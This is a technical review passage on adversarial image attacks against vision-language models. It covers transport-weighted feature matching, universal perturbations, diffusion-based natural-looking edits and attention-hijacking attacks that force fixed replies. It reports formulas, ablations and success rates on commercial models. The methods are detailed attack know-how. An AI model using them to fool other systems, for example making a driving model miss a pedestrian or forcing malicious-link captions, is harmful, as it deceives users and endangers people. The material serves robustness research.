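rᵢ = max( 0, maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) )

Here r is 0.8 for the dog and 0.2 for the lawn. Dividing these by their mean of 0.5 gives 1.6 and 0.4. The penalty for departing from the prescribed mass is proportional to these values, so the lawn is penalized a quarter as heavily as the dog for giving up mass. Finally, the method rescales the plan so that all weights add up to 1. The table shows the weights for this example, calculated with Jia and colleagues' settings, which include a smoothing term that gives some weight to higher-cost matches.

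| Match | Cost | Weight, all mass used | Weight, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 0.2 | 44% | 81% |
| Dog to sofa | 0.7 | 6% | 11% |
| Lawn to cat | 0.8 | 6% | 1% |
| Lawn to sofa | 0.9 | 44% | 7% |

Most of the effort now goes into making the dog resemble a cat. The local loss has little effect on the lawn, though the global loss still pulls the whole picture towards the target. As a side effect, the victim model may describe a cat on a lawn, which is neither the source nor the target.

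Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, one step guided by transport helps more on the victim than one step that weights all cluster pairs equally. In their two-cluster example, correct pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and wrong pairs 0.1. A small change that helps on the victim raises each correct pair's similarity by 0.01 and lowers each wrong pair's by 0.02. This lowers the average over all four pairs, so equal matching moves in the opposite direction. Transport puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the correct pairs and so moves in the helpful direction. The proof covers ordinary transport, not the relaxed version, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish whether any commercial model meets the assumptions.

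### Which part of the attack does the work

IAU-FOA has two more components. One gives surrogates more weight when their alignment with the target has just improved. The other optimises the perturbation on copies of the image with altered brightness and colour balance, so that the result depends less on how a particular system prepares images. Jia and colleagues switched off one component at a time and tested each version on six commercial models with 100 image pairs.

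| Version | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% |
| Ordinary transport instead of relaxed | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for all surrogates | 80.0% |
| No matching of clusters | 69.2% |
| No changes to brightness and colour | 67.5% |

Matching clusters clearly helps, but so do the much simpler changes to brightness and colour. The relaxed transport, the main new idea, adds only 4.3 points, which is hard to tell from chance here. When Jia and colleagues varied the number of clusters on the same number of pairs, the mean rate was 82.2% with six clusters, 79.3% with eight and 85.5% with ten, and there is no obvious reason why eight should be worse than both six and ten. Relaxing the rule equally for all clusters, without regard to their counterparts, brought no improvement on the three models where they tried it.

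The number of clusters and other settings were also chosen based on results from these commercial models. The attack computes no gradients through the models and sends them no queries while it builds an image, but its design benefited from many earlier queries to them.

### Five commercial models in August 2026

In their most recent test, Jia and colleagues attacked three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. They paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 random COCO images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 out of 255. They compared their attack with M-Attack-v2, which succeeded M-Attack, and with MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of vision models.

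| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA | IAU-FOA, mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.492 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% | 0.509 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.647 |
| Mean | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.542 |

IAU-FOA succeeded about twice as often as the older attacks on the GPT-5.6 models, but only slightly more often on Claude Opus 5. It succeeded less often on these models than it had on their predecessors in the main experiment, where the rate was 69.6% of pairs on GPT-5.5 and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. But it succeeded more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on the older Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

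The victim model describes the adversarial image and the target image in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. GPT-4o is also instructed to ignore fine details and not to mark a description down for extra information that does not contradict the other. A description of a cat and a dog on a lawn could therefore pass when the target is a cat on a sofa. Nobody asked the models whether the source image's content was still there, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did in their strict test. The 25-word limit also leaves little room to mention remnants of the source. The 66.7% success rate is therefore the share of cases in which the short description was mainly about the target's subject, and the share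 in which the source had disappeared is probably lower.

Under the same judge and threshold, the failed Chain of Attack images passed in only about one case in a thousand, so unrelated pictures rarely pass by chance. In the main experiment on commercial models, the clean source and target images were about as similar where the attack succeeded (average CLIP similarity 0.475) as where it failed (0.466), so it did not succeed mainly on pairs that were already alike.

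The perturbation is also larger than in many attacks on open models. Its budget of 16/255 is four times the 4/255 that VEAttack used for its main results. In the three examples that Jia and colleagues show, the structural similarity between the altered and original images averages 0.77, where 1 means identical. A viewer would probably notice the noise when comparing the two images, but without the original would still recognise the dog and might mistake the noise for poor compression.

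### The same attack at 90% and at 22%

The subtitle of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three OpenAI models that were current in early 2025. Later tests of the same attack gave very different results.

| Test | Victim | Surrogates | Image pairs | Similarity required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | One | 100 | Above 0.3 | 66.0% |
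| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Two | 100 | Above 0.3 | 89.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | One | 100 | Above 0.3 | 34.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Two | 100 | Above 0.3 | 63.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Five | 1,000 | 0.5 or more | 53.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Five | 1,000 | 0.5 or more | 28.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Five | 1,000 | 0.5 or more | 21.9% |

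With a single surrogate, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 66% on GPT-4.1. With two surrogates, it reached 89% on GPT-4.1, close to the rate claimed in the subtitle, so the lower figures don't necessarily refute the original claim. GPT-5-mini does seem harder to fool than GPT-4.1, because its rates were 26 to 32 points lower under otherwise equal conditions.

The lower rates in the test by Jia and colleagues cannot be attributed to the newer models alone, because the threshold for success was also higher. Both teams say they follow the evaluation protocol of M-Attack and FOA-Attack, but Jia and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.5, while the other team requires a score above 0.3. On the scale both use, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that the descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. An example from Xie and colleagues could fall in this range.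 The source image showed a rooster in a field, the target showed a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the victim model reported "A small bus traveling down a street". Their own judge, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1, gave this 0.5 because the model was fooled but had not described the target. A similarity score of 0.4 for this pair would count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

The choice of images can matter just as much. On six commercial models, IAU-FOA succeeded for 85.5% of pairs in a test with 100 pairs and for 75.0% in the test with 1,000. The two rival attacks had similar gaps, with 69.0% and 58.9% for MPCAttack and 63.8% and 53.7% for M-Attack-v2, so the difference is not due to tuning, or at least not mainly. The smaller set was about ten points easier, more than twice what the relaxed transport adds.

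Researchers also vary in how well they get a rival's method to work. AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate targeted perturbations, succeeded for 53% of images on GPT-5-mini in the test by Sun and colleagues, but for only 0.9% on GPT-5.5 in the test by Jia and colleagues. The threshold cannot explain this gap, because the average similarity also differs greatly (0.22 and 0.03). The version of the attack may explain it, since a copy of AnyAttack trained with another loss function succeeded for only 5% of images on GPT-5-mini when Sun and colleagues tested it.

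Comparing a rate of 67.7% from one paper with 66.7% from another therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because all the attacks are tested with the same images, victim models and judge, but researchers have usually tuned their own attack more carefully than its rivals.

### Changing one object and leaving the rest

Aligning an image with a target image affects the whole scene, because the target brings its own background. For many deceptions, an attacker would rather change a single object. A description that turns a dog on a lawn into a cat on the same lawn fits everything else a reader may know about the picture. Written as a loss, the aim has two parts:

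loss = Σ (object patches) D(xᵢ, target object) + μ · Σ (other patches) D(xᵢ, xᵢ in the clean image)

D is a distance between features, and μ sets how strictly the attack protects the rest of the scene. Protecting it is difficult because attention in a transformer lets every patch take in information from all the others. By the last layer, the features of a patch on the dog also reflect the lawn, so changing them can alter the rest of the description.

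*V-Attack*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, avoids these mixed features. Inside an attention layer, every patch produces a value vector, which holds the information it passes to other patches. This vector describes the patch more specifically than the patch's final features do. V-Attack uses a text prompt to find the vectors that represent the object to be replaced, such as "dog", and moves them towards the new object.

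*AdvEDM* (NeurIPS 2025) targets VLMs that make decisions for robots and self-driving cars. One version removes an object from the model's perception and another adds one, and both leave the rest of the scene alone so that the model's plan still fits the task. If an attack turned a street into a beach, the model would probably produce a plan that the vehicle could not carry out. If only a pedestrian disappears, the model can produce a plan that is workable but wrong. Ji, Sun and colleagues had already removed single words from captions in 2020, but they trained their attack against the captioner itself.

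The rates in the tables above don't show how well such attacks work. A judge that compares main subjects may overlook a missing object, and it would give a high score to an attack that also replaced the dog and half of the garden. A fair test has to measure separately whether the chosen object changed and whether everything else stayed the same, because an attack can easily succeed at one by failing at the other.

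### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every source image. A universal targeted attack computes one for each target and adds it to any picture. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, define the aim as minimising the average loss over images x:

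min over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255: average over x of loss( x + δ, Iₜ )

Like CaptionFool's pattern, such a perturbation is reusable, but the attacker can find it without access to the victim.

A perturbation made for one image rarely works on another. In an example by Lu and colleagues, FOA-Attack made a model report a cat in the source image by exploiting that image's shadows. The same perturbation failed on a different image without those shadows. A universal perturbation cannot rely on the contents of any one image, so it must itself contain the target's features.

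Optimising it is correspondingly harder, because every step draws a random source image, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target, and the gradients vary so much that progress stalls. To reduce this variance, Lu and colleagues compare each source crop with several target crops at once. If the crops are independent, averaging over m of them divides the gradient variance due to the target crop by m. One of the target crops always shows the area where the surrogate's attention is highest. Their attack also gives more weight to clusters that already resemble some part of the target, much as IAU-FOA does.

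The perturbation's starting point also matters, because the attacker typically has fewer than 20 source images per target. Lu and colleagues first train a general perturbation on many different targets, then adapt it to the one they want. After 50 steps of adaptation, it roughly matched or beat a perturbation optimised from scratch for 300 steps. On images not used in the optimisation, the attack's success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

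With DarkLLM, the attacker doesn't need a target image. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model to turn an instruction, such as a request to make a VLM describe a given scene, into a vector that represents the attack. A second network turns this vector into a perturbation without receiving the source image, so the perturbation has to work on any picture. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the attacker only has to write a sentence for each new target, with no further optimisation.

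The larger version of DarkLLM succeeded for 58.6% of images on GPT-5-mini, 60.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 67.7% on GPT-4o. These rates use the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3, and the average similarity on GPT-4o was only 0.28. The successful images scored at least 0.3 each, so they contribute at least 0.677 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20 to that average, which leaves at most 0.08. An image that reached 0.5 scored at least 0.2 above the threshold, so at most 0.08 / 0.2, or about 40% of the images, can have reached 0.5. With the 0.5 threshold that Jia and colleagues used, more than a quarter of all images would therefore change from success to failure.

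## Natural-looking adversarial images made with diffusion models, from 2023

With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255, and the result often looks like noise over the photograph. Attacks that use a diffusion model drop this limit and try to make the altered image look natural. Some hide the target's meaning in a picture that still looks like the source. Some visibly change colours, textures or details but keep the scene recognizable. Others generate a new picture from a written instruction, intended to mislead the model but not people.

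### How a diffusion model generates and edits an image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and teaching a network to predict that noise. If x₀ is the clean image and n the noise, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.64, a value in the clean image is 0.5 and the noise is 1.0. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, its estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575. A single estimate is rough, so the model removes only a little noise at a time and then predicts again.

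A diffusion model generates a picture from pure noise, usually guided by a text prompt. It edits a photograph by adding some noise and then removing it. A moderate amount of noise erases fine texture but keeps the layout, so the result resembles the original. Stable Diffusion, which several of these attacks use, works on a compressed version of the image that a decoder then turns into pixels.

The predicted noise ε(x_t) also shows how to make the image more natural. The direction in which its probability under the model rises fastest is called the score:

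∇ log p(x_t) = −ε(x_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

### Pulling each step towards the target

An attacker wants an image that is probable given the target, not just probable. By Bayes' theorem, the score for this is the ordinary score plus the gradient of log p(target | x_t). The attacker cannot compute the second term for the victim model, so the similarity of CLIP features takes its place:

guided score = ∇ log p(x_t) + s · ∇ cos( f(x_t), f(target image) )

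The first term pulls the image towards natural pictures in general, the second pulls it towards the target, and s sets the strength of the second pull. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, base their attack AdvDiffVLM on this idea. (In their printed formula, the similarity term has a minus sign, which would push the image away from the target. Their pseudocode has a plus there but adds the predicted noise instead of subtracting it. Since the attack works, the code presumably has both signs right.)

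A single step is easier to follow in Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), which Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) present in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + σ_t · ε̂_t + γ · clip( ∇ cos( f(a), f(r) ), δ )

Here μ(x_t) is the model's prediction of the slightly less noisy image, a is a region of that prediction and r is a region of the target. In ordinary generation, the middle term is fresh random noise. PSI instead works out in advance which noise would lead back to the source. It makes a series of noisy copies x̂_t of the source and sets

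ε̂_t = ( x̂_{t−1} − μ(x̂_t) ) / σ_t

Without the attack term, substituting this into the step gives exactly x̂_{t−1}, so denoising would end at the source image. The attack term shifts the result to a nearby image.

Suppose that for one image value, the prediction μ is 0.50 and the stored noise contributes −0.03. The gradient is 0.004, so raising the value would bring the region closer to the target. PSI limits the gradient to δ = 0.0025 and multiplies it by γ = 20, which gives 0.05. The new value is 0.50 − 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.52, compared with 0.47 without the attack. The next denoising step starts from 0.52 and tends to undo changes that do not fit a natural picture, and the attack then moves the image toward the target again.

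### Hiding a target in the source image

AdvDiffVLM adds noise to the source image up to a fifth of the way through the diffusion process, then removes the noise under guidance from four CLIP encoders. At every step, it copies small squares of the noised source back into the image. It picks these squares more often from the areas that matter most for recognizing the source, so more of the target's features end up outside those areas. The attack repeats the procedure ten times, each time starting from its last result.

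Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the victim model's description contains the target's main object. By this measure, AdvDiffVLM succeeded for 66.7% of images on BLIP-2, against 51.8% for the best attack with a pixel budget. The lead was smaller on commercial models. With 100 images, AdvDiffVLM reached 37% on GPT-4V (against 35% for the rival attack), 26% on Microsoft's Copilot (25%), 17% on Gemini (12%) and 58% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot (50%). Chance could explain differences of this size. AdvDiffVLM was clearly faster, taking 139 seconds per image against 732. In one success, GPT-4V described a picture of a bird on a branch as a skateboarder performing a trick on a ramp.

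Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, keep the result closer to the source. Their attack, AGD, lets the diffusion model rebuild the source undisturbed for the first 95 of 100 steps and guides it towards the target only in the last five. Guidance this late cannot rearrange the scene, because changes to the predicted noise have little effect on the estimate of the clean image by then. Changing the predicted noise by 0.1 shifts that estimate by 0.075 when ᾱ_t is 0.64, but by only 0.01 later, when ᾱ_t is 0.99.

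Because so few steps remain, AGD searches for a good direction within each one. It simulates the denoising up to 50 times and averages the directions it finds. With one simulation instead of 50, the success rate on BLIP-2 fell from 89.4% to 38.9%. The longer search also left the image closer to the source, which is unusual because more successful attacks normally change the image more visibly.

| Victim | AdvDiffVLM | AGD |
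|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 84.4% | 95.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.4% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 16.4% | 30.5% |

In this test by Xia and colleagues, AGD had the higher rate on all five open models. But the comparison may favour AGD. AGD's image-quality scores differ between victim models, while AdvDiffVLM's are identical for all of them. This suggests that the researchers made new AGD images for each victim but used a single set for AdvDiffVLM. They did not test any commercial models. The rates also depend heavily on who runs the test, as AdvDiffVLM had reached 91.2% on LLaVA-1.5 in its developers' experiments.

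PSI guides the image less uniformly. A segmentation model picks out an object in the target image, and the first steps align the source with that object alone. The reference region then grows until it covers the whole target, so the main subject enters before the background. At each step, PSI also draws four random regions of the current image and changes the one that most resembles the reference. A separate test of M-Attack supports starting with the main subject. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded for 81.4% of images when the target was cropped to its main object and for 73.8% with the full target.

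Yao and colleagues tested PSI on commercial models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was again the judge, with the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 13.1% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| M-Attack | 73.8% | 71.4% | 77.9% | 12.4% | 54.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 75.8% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 14.6% | 56.5% |
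| PSI | 78.6% | 75.8% | 81.4% | 21.8% | 62.8% |

The last column excludes successes in which GPT-5's description contained a warning sign such as "overlay" or "artifact". This stricter rate is more useful because a false description with such a warning sign is unlikely to deceive a careful reader.

According to Yao and colleagues, natural-looking images transfer better because the surrogate and the victim were both trained on natural pictures. When they sorted the images of earlier attacks by a naturalness score, success on GPT-5 rose from 14.7% in the lowest group to 52.3% in the highest. But the groups mix images from weak and strong attacks, so the difference may have other causes. Their ablation gives more direct evidence. PSI still succeeded for 75.5% of images on GPT-5 when a pixel budget of 16/255 replaced the diffusion model, only 3.1 points less than with it. It succeeded for 22.8%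 without the changing regions. Most of the transfer therefore comes from aligning regions, which M-Attack and FOA-Attack also do. The diffusion model mainly improves how the image looks. It cut the BRISQUE score, which rates a single image for noise, blur and similar flaws, from 51.5 to 22.1 (lower is better).

Some models could still detect PSI's images when prompted to look for manipulation. GPT-5 flagged 82% of them, and Gemini and Grok each flagged 85%, while none of the three flagged a clean image. Many of the clues were implausible details in the scene, such as odd relations between objects or a mismatched perspective, which an image can contain and still score well for naturalness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none of PSI's images, although it was the hardest model to fool.

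### Changing what people can see

SCA, by Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), is an untargeted attack on image classifiers that allows visible changes as long as the scene keeps its meaning. Hidden-target attacks, by contrast, are meant to leave the picture unchanged. In SCA's main example, the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the foam change, while the cup and its surroundings stay the same.

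LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, first writes a detailed caption of the photograph. The caption guides the diffusion model as it turns the photograph into noise and then back into a picture. Like PSI, SCA stores the noise that leads back to the photograph. It then changes only the starting point x_T, over ten rounds, so that the finished picture confuses a classifier.

Computing the gradient through all the denoising steps would take too much memory. SCA therefore makes small random changes to the starting point, observes how the finished picture responds and combines this with the classifier's gradient:

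gradient ≈ ∂L/∂D · (1/Nσ) · Σₙ [ D(x_T + σδₙ) − D(x_T) ] · δₙ

D is the complete denoising process, L the classifier's loss, δₙ a random direction and σ the size of the change. Without this estimate, Pan and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier it was built on for only 12.3% of images, compared with 89.0% for the full version. That classifier already misclassified 8.9% of the clean images.

The picture drifted away from the original when the caption was short ("a coffee cup with a heart-shaped design in the foam"), but stayed close to it when a longer caption also described the saucer, the spoon and the flowered tablecloth. With no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed.

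In Pan and colleagues' comparison, SCA and an earlier diffusion attack, ACA, have nearly the same success on classifiers other than the surrogate. Depending on the surrogate, the averages over these nine classifiers are 54.5% to 59.3% for SCA and 54.4% to 59.5% for ACA. The paper's table shows SCA three to four percentage points ahead because SCA's averages include the surrogate itself, on which success is always high, and ACA's leave it out. SCA is faster, taking 10 seconds per image against ACA's 125, and its images stay closer to the source. Its LPIPS score, a distance between the images' features in a neural network, was 0.136, and ACA's was 0.597.

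The 2023 semantic attacks of Wang, Duan and colleagues also targeted classifiers, which are a much easier test for such attacks than captioners. A cup with a new pattern is still a cup, so any other label is wrong. But a caption may also mention the pattern, the tablecloth and the lettering, so an accurate caption changes when an edit alters those details. Success against a classifier therefore doesn't show that the same edit would make a captioner produce a false description.

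### Generating an image from an instruction

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, do without a source photograph. The attacker writes an instruction, and the method, InSUR, looks for an image x that meets two conditions:

x ∈ S(text) and M(x) ∈ A(text)

S(text) is the set of images that fit the instruction, M is the victim model, and A(text) is the set of answers that contradict the instruction. If the instruction is "a fire engine", the image must show a fire engine and the model must call it something else.

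A simple approach is to generate the picture, measure the victim's error and send the gradient back through every denoising step. This is slow, and it can exploit weaknesses in the image generator as well as in the victim. The generator may then draw something other than a fire engine, in which case the victim's answer would be right. Another approach uses the gradient at the finished picture to change the noisy picture at an early step, but the two pictures may need to change in different directions.

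InSUR's sampler instead begins each step by taking one to four large denoising steps to get a rough version of the finished picture, g(x_t). It measures the error on this rough version, changes the current noisy picture to increase that error, and then takes the normal, smaller step. A second chain generates the same picture without the attack, and the method limits the distance between the two.

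InSUR can apply the instruction to one area of the image and leave the generator free elsewhere, so that the attack can also use the background. It can also generate 3D objects, for which it averages the error over many camera positions so that the attack works from more than one angle. Hu and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods and describe their 3D objects as the first of this kind made from language alone.

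The right answer is harder to know when a picture is generated from text. Anyone can compare an edited photograph with the original, but the only reference for a generated picture is its prompt, which image generators do not always follow. Even the picture generated without the attack may be wrong, in which case staying close to it would not help. Hu and colleagues use a taxonomy of labels to define more clearly what counts as an error in the model's answer, so that calling a fire engine a "truck" can be treated differently from calling it a "banana".

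### When the false caption is true

If an edit adds a recognizable cat to the picture, a model that reports a cat is correct. The tables above would still count this as a successful attack.

The method can lead to such edits. Yao and colleagues describe their goal as the product of two quantities: how well the image matches the target's features and how natural it is. A photograph of the target would score very high on both. Only the limits that keep the result close to the source stop the attack from drawing the target outright, and a stronger pull toward the target works against those limits. Guo and colleagues found that AdvDiffVLM's images showed obvious features of the target when the method did not copy squares back from the source.

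Even with the squares, it is unclear what people see in these images. Xia and colleagues show an AdvDiffVLM image in which they say the target, a motorcycle, is easy to spot. Yao and colleagues call the changes made by the same attack imperceptible. The two teams showed different pictures, each was presenting a rival attack, and neither asked viewers what they saw.

| Attack | Evidence that the original content survives | Human raters |
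|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | Four image-quality scores, three of which compare with other images | None |
| AGD | Three scores for similarity to the source | None |
| PSI | One similarity score, one quality score, and checks by language models for signs of tampering | None |
| SCA | Four scores for similarity to the source, including CLIP | None |

Similarity scores don't measure whether a person would notice an added object. Structural similarity, for example, is an average over the whole picture. If a clearly visible cat covers 3% of the image and the similarity there is 0.3, while everything else is untouched, the average is 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 1 = 0.979. That is higher than the averages for both AGD and AdvDiffVLM, which scored about 0.84 and 0.61 in the same test. Quality scores such as BRISQUE are even less relevant here, because a well-drawn cat adds no noise or blur. CLIP similarity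 does depend on the image's content, but it can miss a small object.

Pan and colleagues criticize ACA with an example. The source image shows a woman sitting in a sled and a man standing beside her, but the woman is missing from ACA's version. A captioner that mentioned only the man would describe the edited image correctly, but would be counted as fooled if its output were compared with the original caption.

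Some cases fall in between. PSI had altered a picture of shoes towards a giraffe, and when Yao and colleagues amplified the changes, a giraffe-like pattern appeared on the shoes. "Shoes with a faint giraffe pattern" might then be a fair description, but "a giraffe" is not. In one of their failures, donut-like shapes became noticeable in the large smooth areas of the source image.

Researchers could settle much of this by showing people the adversarial images without the originals and asking them the same question the model was given. Suppose the model reports the target for 60 of 100 images, and viewers see it in 15 of those 60. Then the attack has produced at most 45 false reports. A few viewers per image would give a rough estimate.

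The objection is weaker when the model also omits or denies something that is still clearly visible. Yao and colleagues show a PSI image in which GPT-5 failed to recognize a handgun. If people can still see the gun, the description is seriously incomplete, even if the attack also added a trace of something else. The strict test by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, which requires the model to deny that the source is present, detects this kind of error, but someone still has to confirm that the source remains visible.

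### Keeping models from reading private images

The same techniques could protect a photograph from automatic analysis. The owner would edit it before posting so that friends recognize the scene but a VLM describes it wrongly. Yao and colleagues mention privacy protection as a possible use of their work. The owner's task is easier than an attacker's in one respect, because any wrong description is enough.

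The owner may also want the edit to be reversible, so that an authorised recipient can recover the original. TheNoise stored in PSI and SCA already makes this possible by running the denoising again without the attack term, apart from small losses when the decoder turns the compressed image into pixels. But the noise maps for all the steps together take up more space than the image they encode. The difference between the edited and original photographs would be more compact, and it could be encrypted so that only the recipient can subtract it. If a website compresses the edited photograph again, the subtraction restores the original only approximately.

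Visible edits would be unsuitable for some private images. SCA changed the lettering on a coffee cup, which hardly matters, but the same change on a payslip or prescription would mislead its intended readers. Transfer between models is also a bigger problem for the owner than for an attacker. An attacker needs the image to work on only one model at one time, but a posted photograph may stay online for years and be processed by models that did not exist when the owner edited it.

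## False descriptions that stay coherent, from 2023

Most of the success rates so far come from one description per image. But users can ask a VLM further questions, and a false description is convincing only if the other answers agree with it. If a model describes a photograph of a dog as a cat on some steps, it should also name the cat as the main object and say that there is a cat and no dog. Few attacks produce such a consistent false account. Many produce a false reply to only one question, and some produce the same reply to every question, which doesn't make a coherent story either.

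### Forcing a fixed text

Output-space attacks compute their loss on the words the VLM writes, as Show-and-Fool did with image-captioning models. The attacker chooses a reply and changes the image so that the VLM is more likely to give that reply to one particular prompt.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) forced captions of their choice with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Their examples include fake information and a caption that sends the reader to a malicious website. They ran 5,000 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Targeted caption attacks almost always succeed on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder, according to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

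In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) made images that cause a model to follow a rule instead of producing a single fixed sentence. In one test, the model had to repeat whatever the user had typed, with two random dictionary words before it and two after it, such as "hexapartite epitomist" and "windling jockeyism". Across five random photographs, this worked 90% of the time on average. They also trained small patches meant to work anywhere in the picture. In many of these patches, words from the intended output, such as "malware" and "download", became legible, so a model that repeats them is partly just reading the picture.

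It is harder to use an image to make a model assert something false than to make it write a fixed string. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar note that Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA write a fixed string 94% of the time at ε = 4/255, but could not make it assert a false fact consistently with the same perturbation budget.

Much of the difficulty comes from the attack's dependence on one prompt. Suppose an attacker optimises a photograph of a dog so that the question "What is the main object?" yields "cat", and stops when "cat" scores 9.0 and "dog" 8.6 (invented numbers). If a user asks "Which animal is this?", the different tokens may shift the scores enough to make "dog" score higher again. If a user asks "Is there a dog here?", the answer depends on the scores for "yes" and "no", which were not in the loss. The dog's features are still largely in the image, so the model will probably output "yes".

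### Keeping the reply when the question changes

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of the question affects the result. When a transformer computes the next word, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. The researchers observed these weights in InternVL-2.5, an open VLM, during an ordinary output-space attack. As the attack progressed, some heads in the middle layers gave more weight to the image and less to the question. This pattern persisted when the altered image also worked with a new question, and broke down when the image failed.

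They therefore added a second loss that demands the pattern directly. For each selected head and each word of the target reply, it compares the average weight on an image token, A_img, with the average weight on a question token, A_txt:

attention loss = Σ max( 0, r − A_img / (A_txt + τ) )²

Here τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and r is 1.5. If the ratio is 0.5, the penalty is (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1. Once the ratio reaches 1.5, the penalty for that head is zero. An image usually has many more tokens than a question, so a ratio of 1.5 is a strict threshold. With 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, it leaves the question at most 5% of the head's total weight.

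Wang and colleagues argue that this limits the damage a new question can do. Call the lead of the target word over its strongest rival the margin. They derive a bound of the form

change in margin ≤ C × (total weight on the question)

for some constant C. If C were 20, a question with 30% of the weight could shift the margin by up to 6, and one with 5% by up to 1. A lead of 2 would be safe only in the second case. The derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly. It also treats the contribution of the words already written as fixed, although in a deep network those words have themselves absorbed information from the question.

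The attack was tested with full access to four open VLMs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each image was optimised for one question and up to two paraphrases, then tested with five new paraphrases and five questions borrowed from other images. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply matched the target character for character.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
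|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | PGD | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

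The attention loss matters most for unrelated questions. In an ablation on InternVL-2.5, the full attack succeeded for 99.6% of both paraphrases and unrelated questions. A version without the attention loss, but with several phrasings in the optimisation and a shrinking step size, succeeded for 90.7% of paraphrases and only 14.0% of unrelated questions.

Attention to the image is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that pushed all attention off the question and spread it evenly over the image. The attack then worked for every original question but only 20.0% of unrelated ones. Perhaps the even spread took attention away from the image tokens that carried the forced reply.

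With a smaller perturbation of 4/255, the attack on InternVL-2.5 still succeeded for 84.8% of paraphrases and 73.6% of unrelated questions. Images built for InternVL-2.5 rarely worked on the other models, which is unsurprising because the method adjusts the attention heads of one network.

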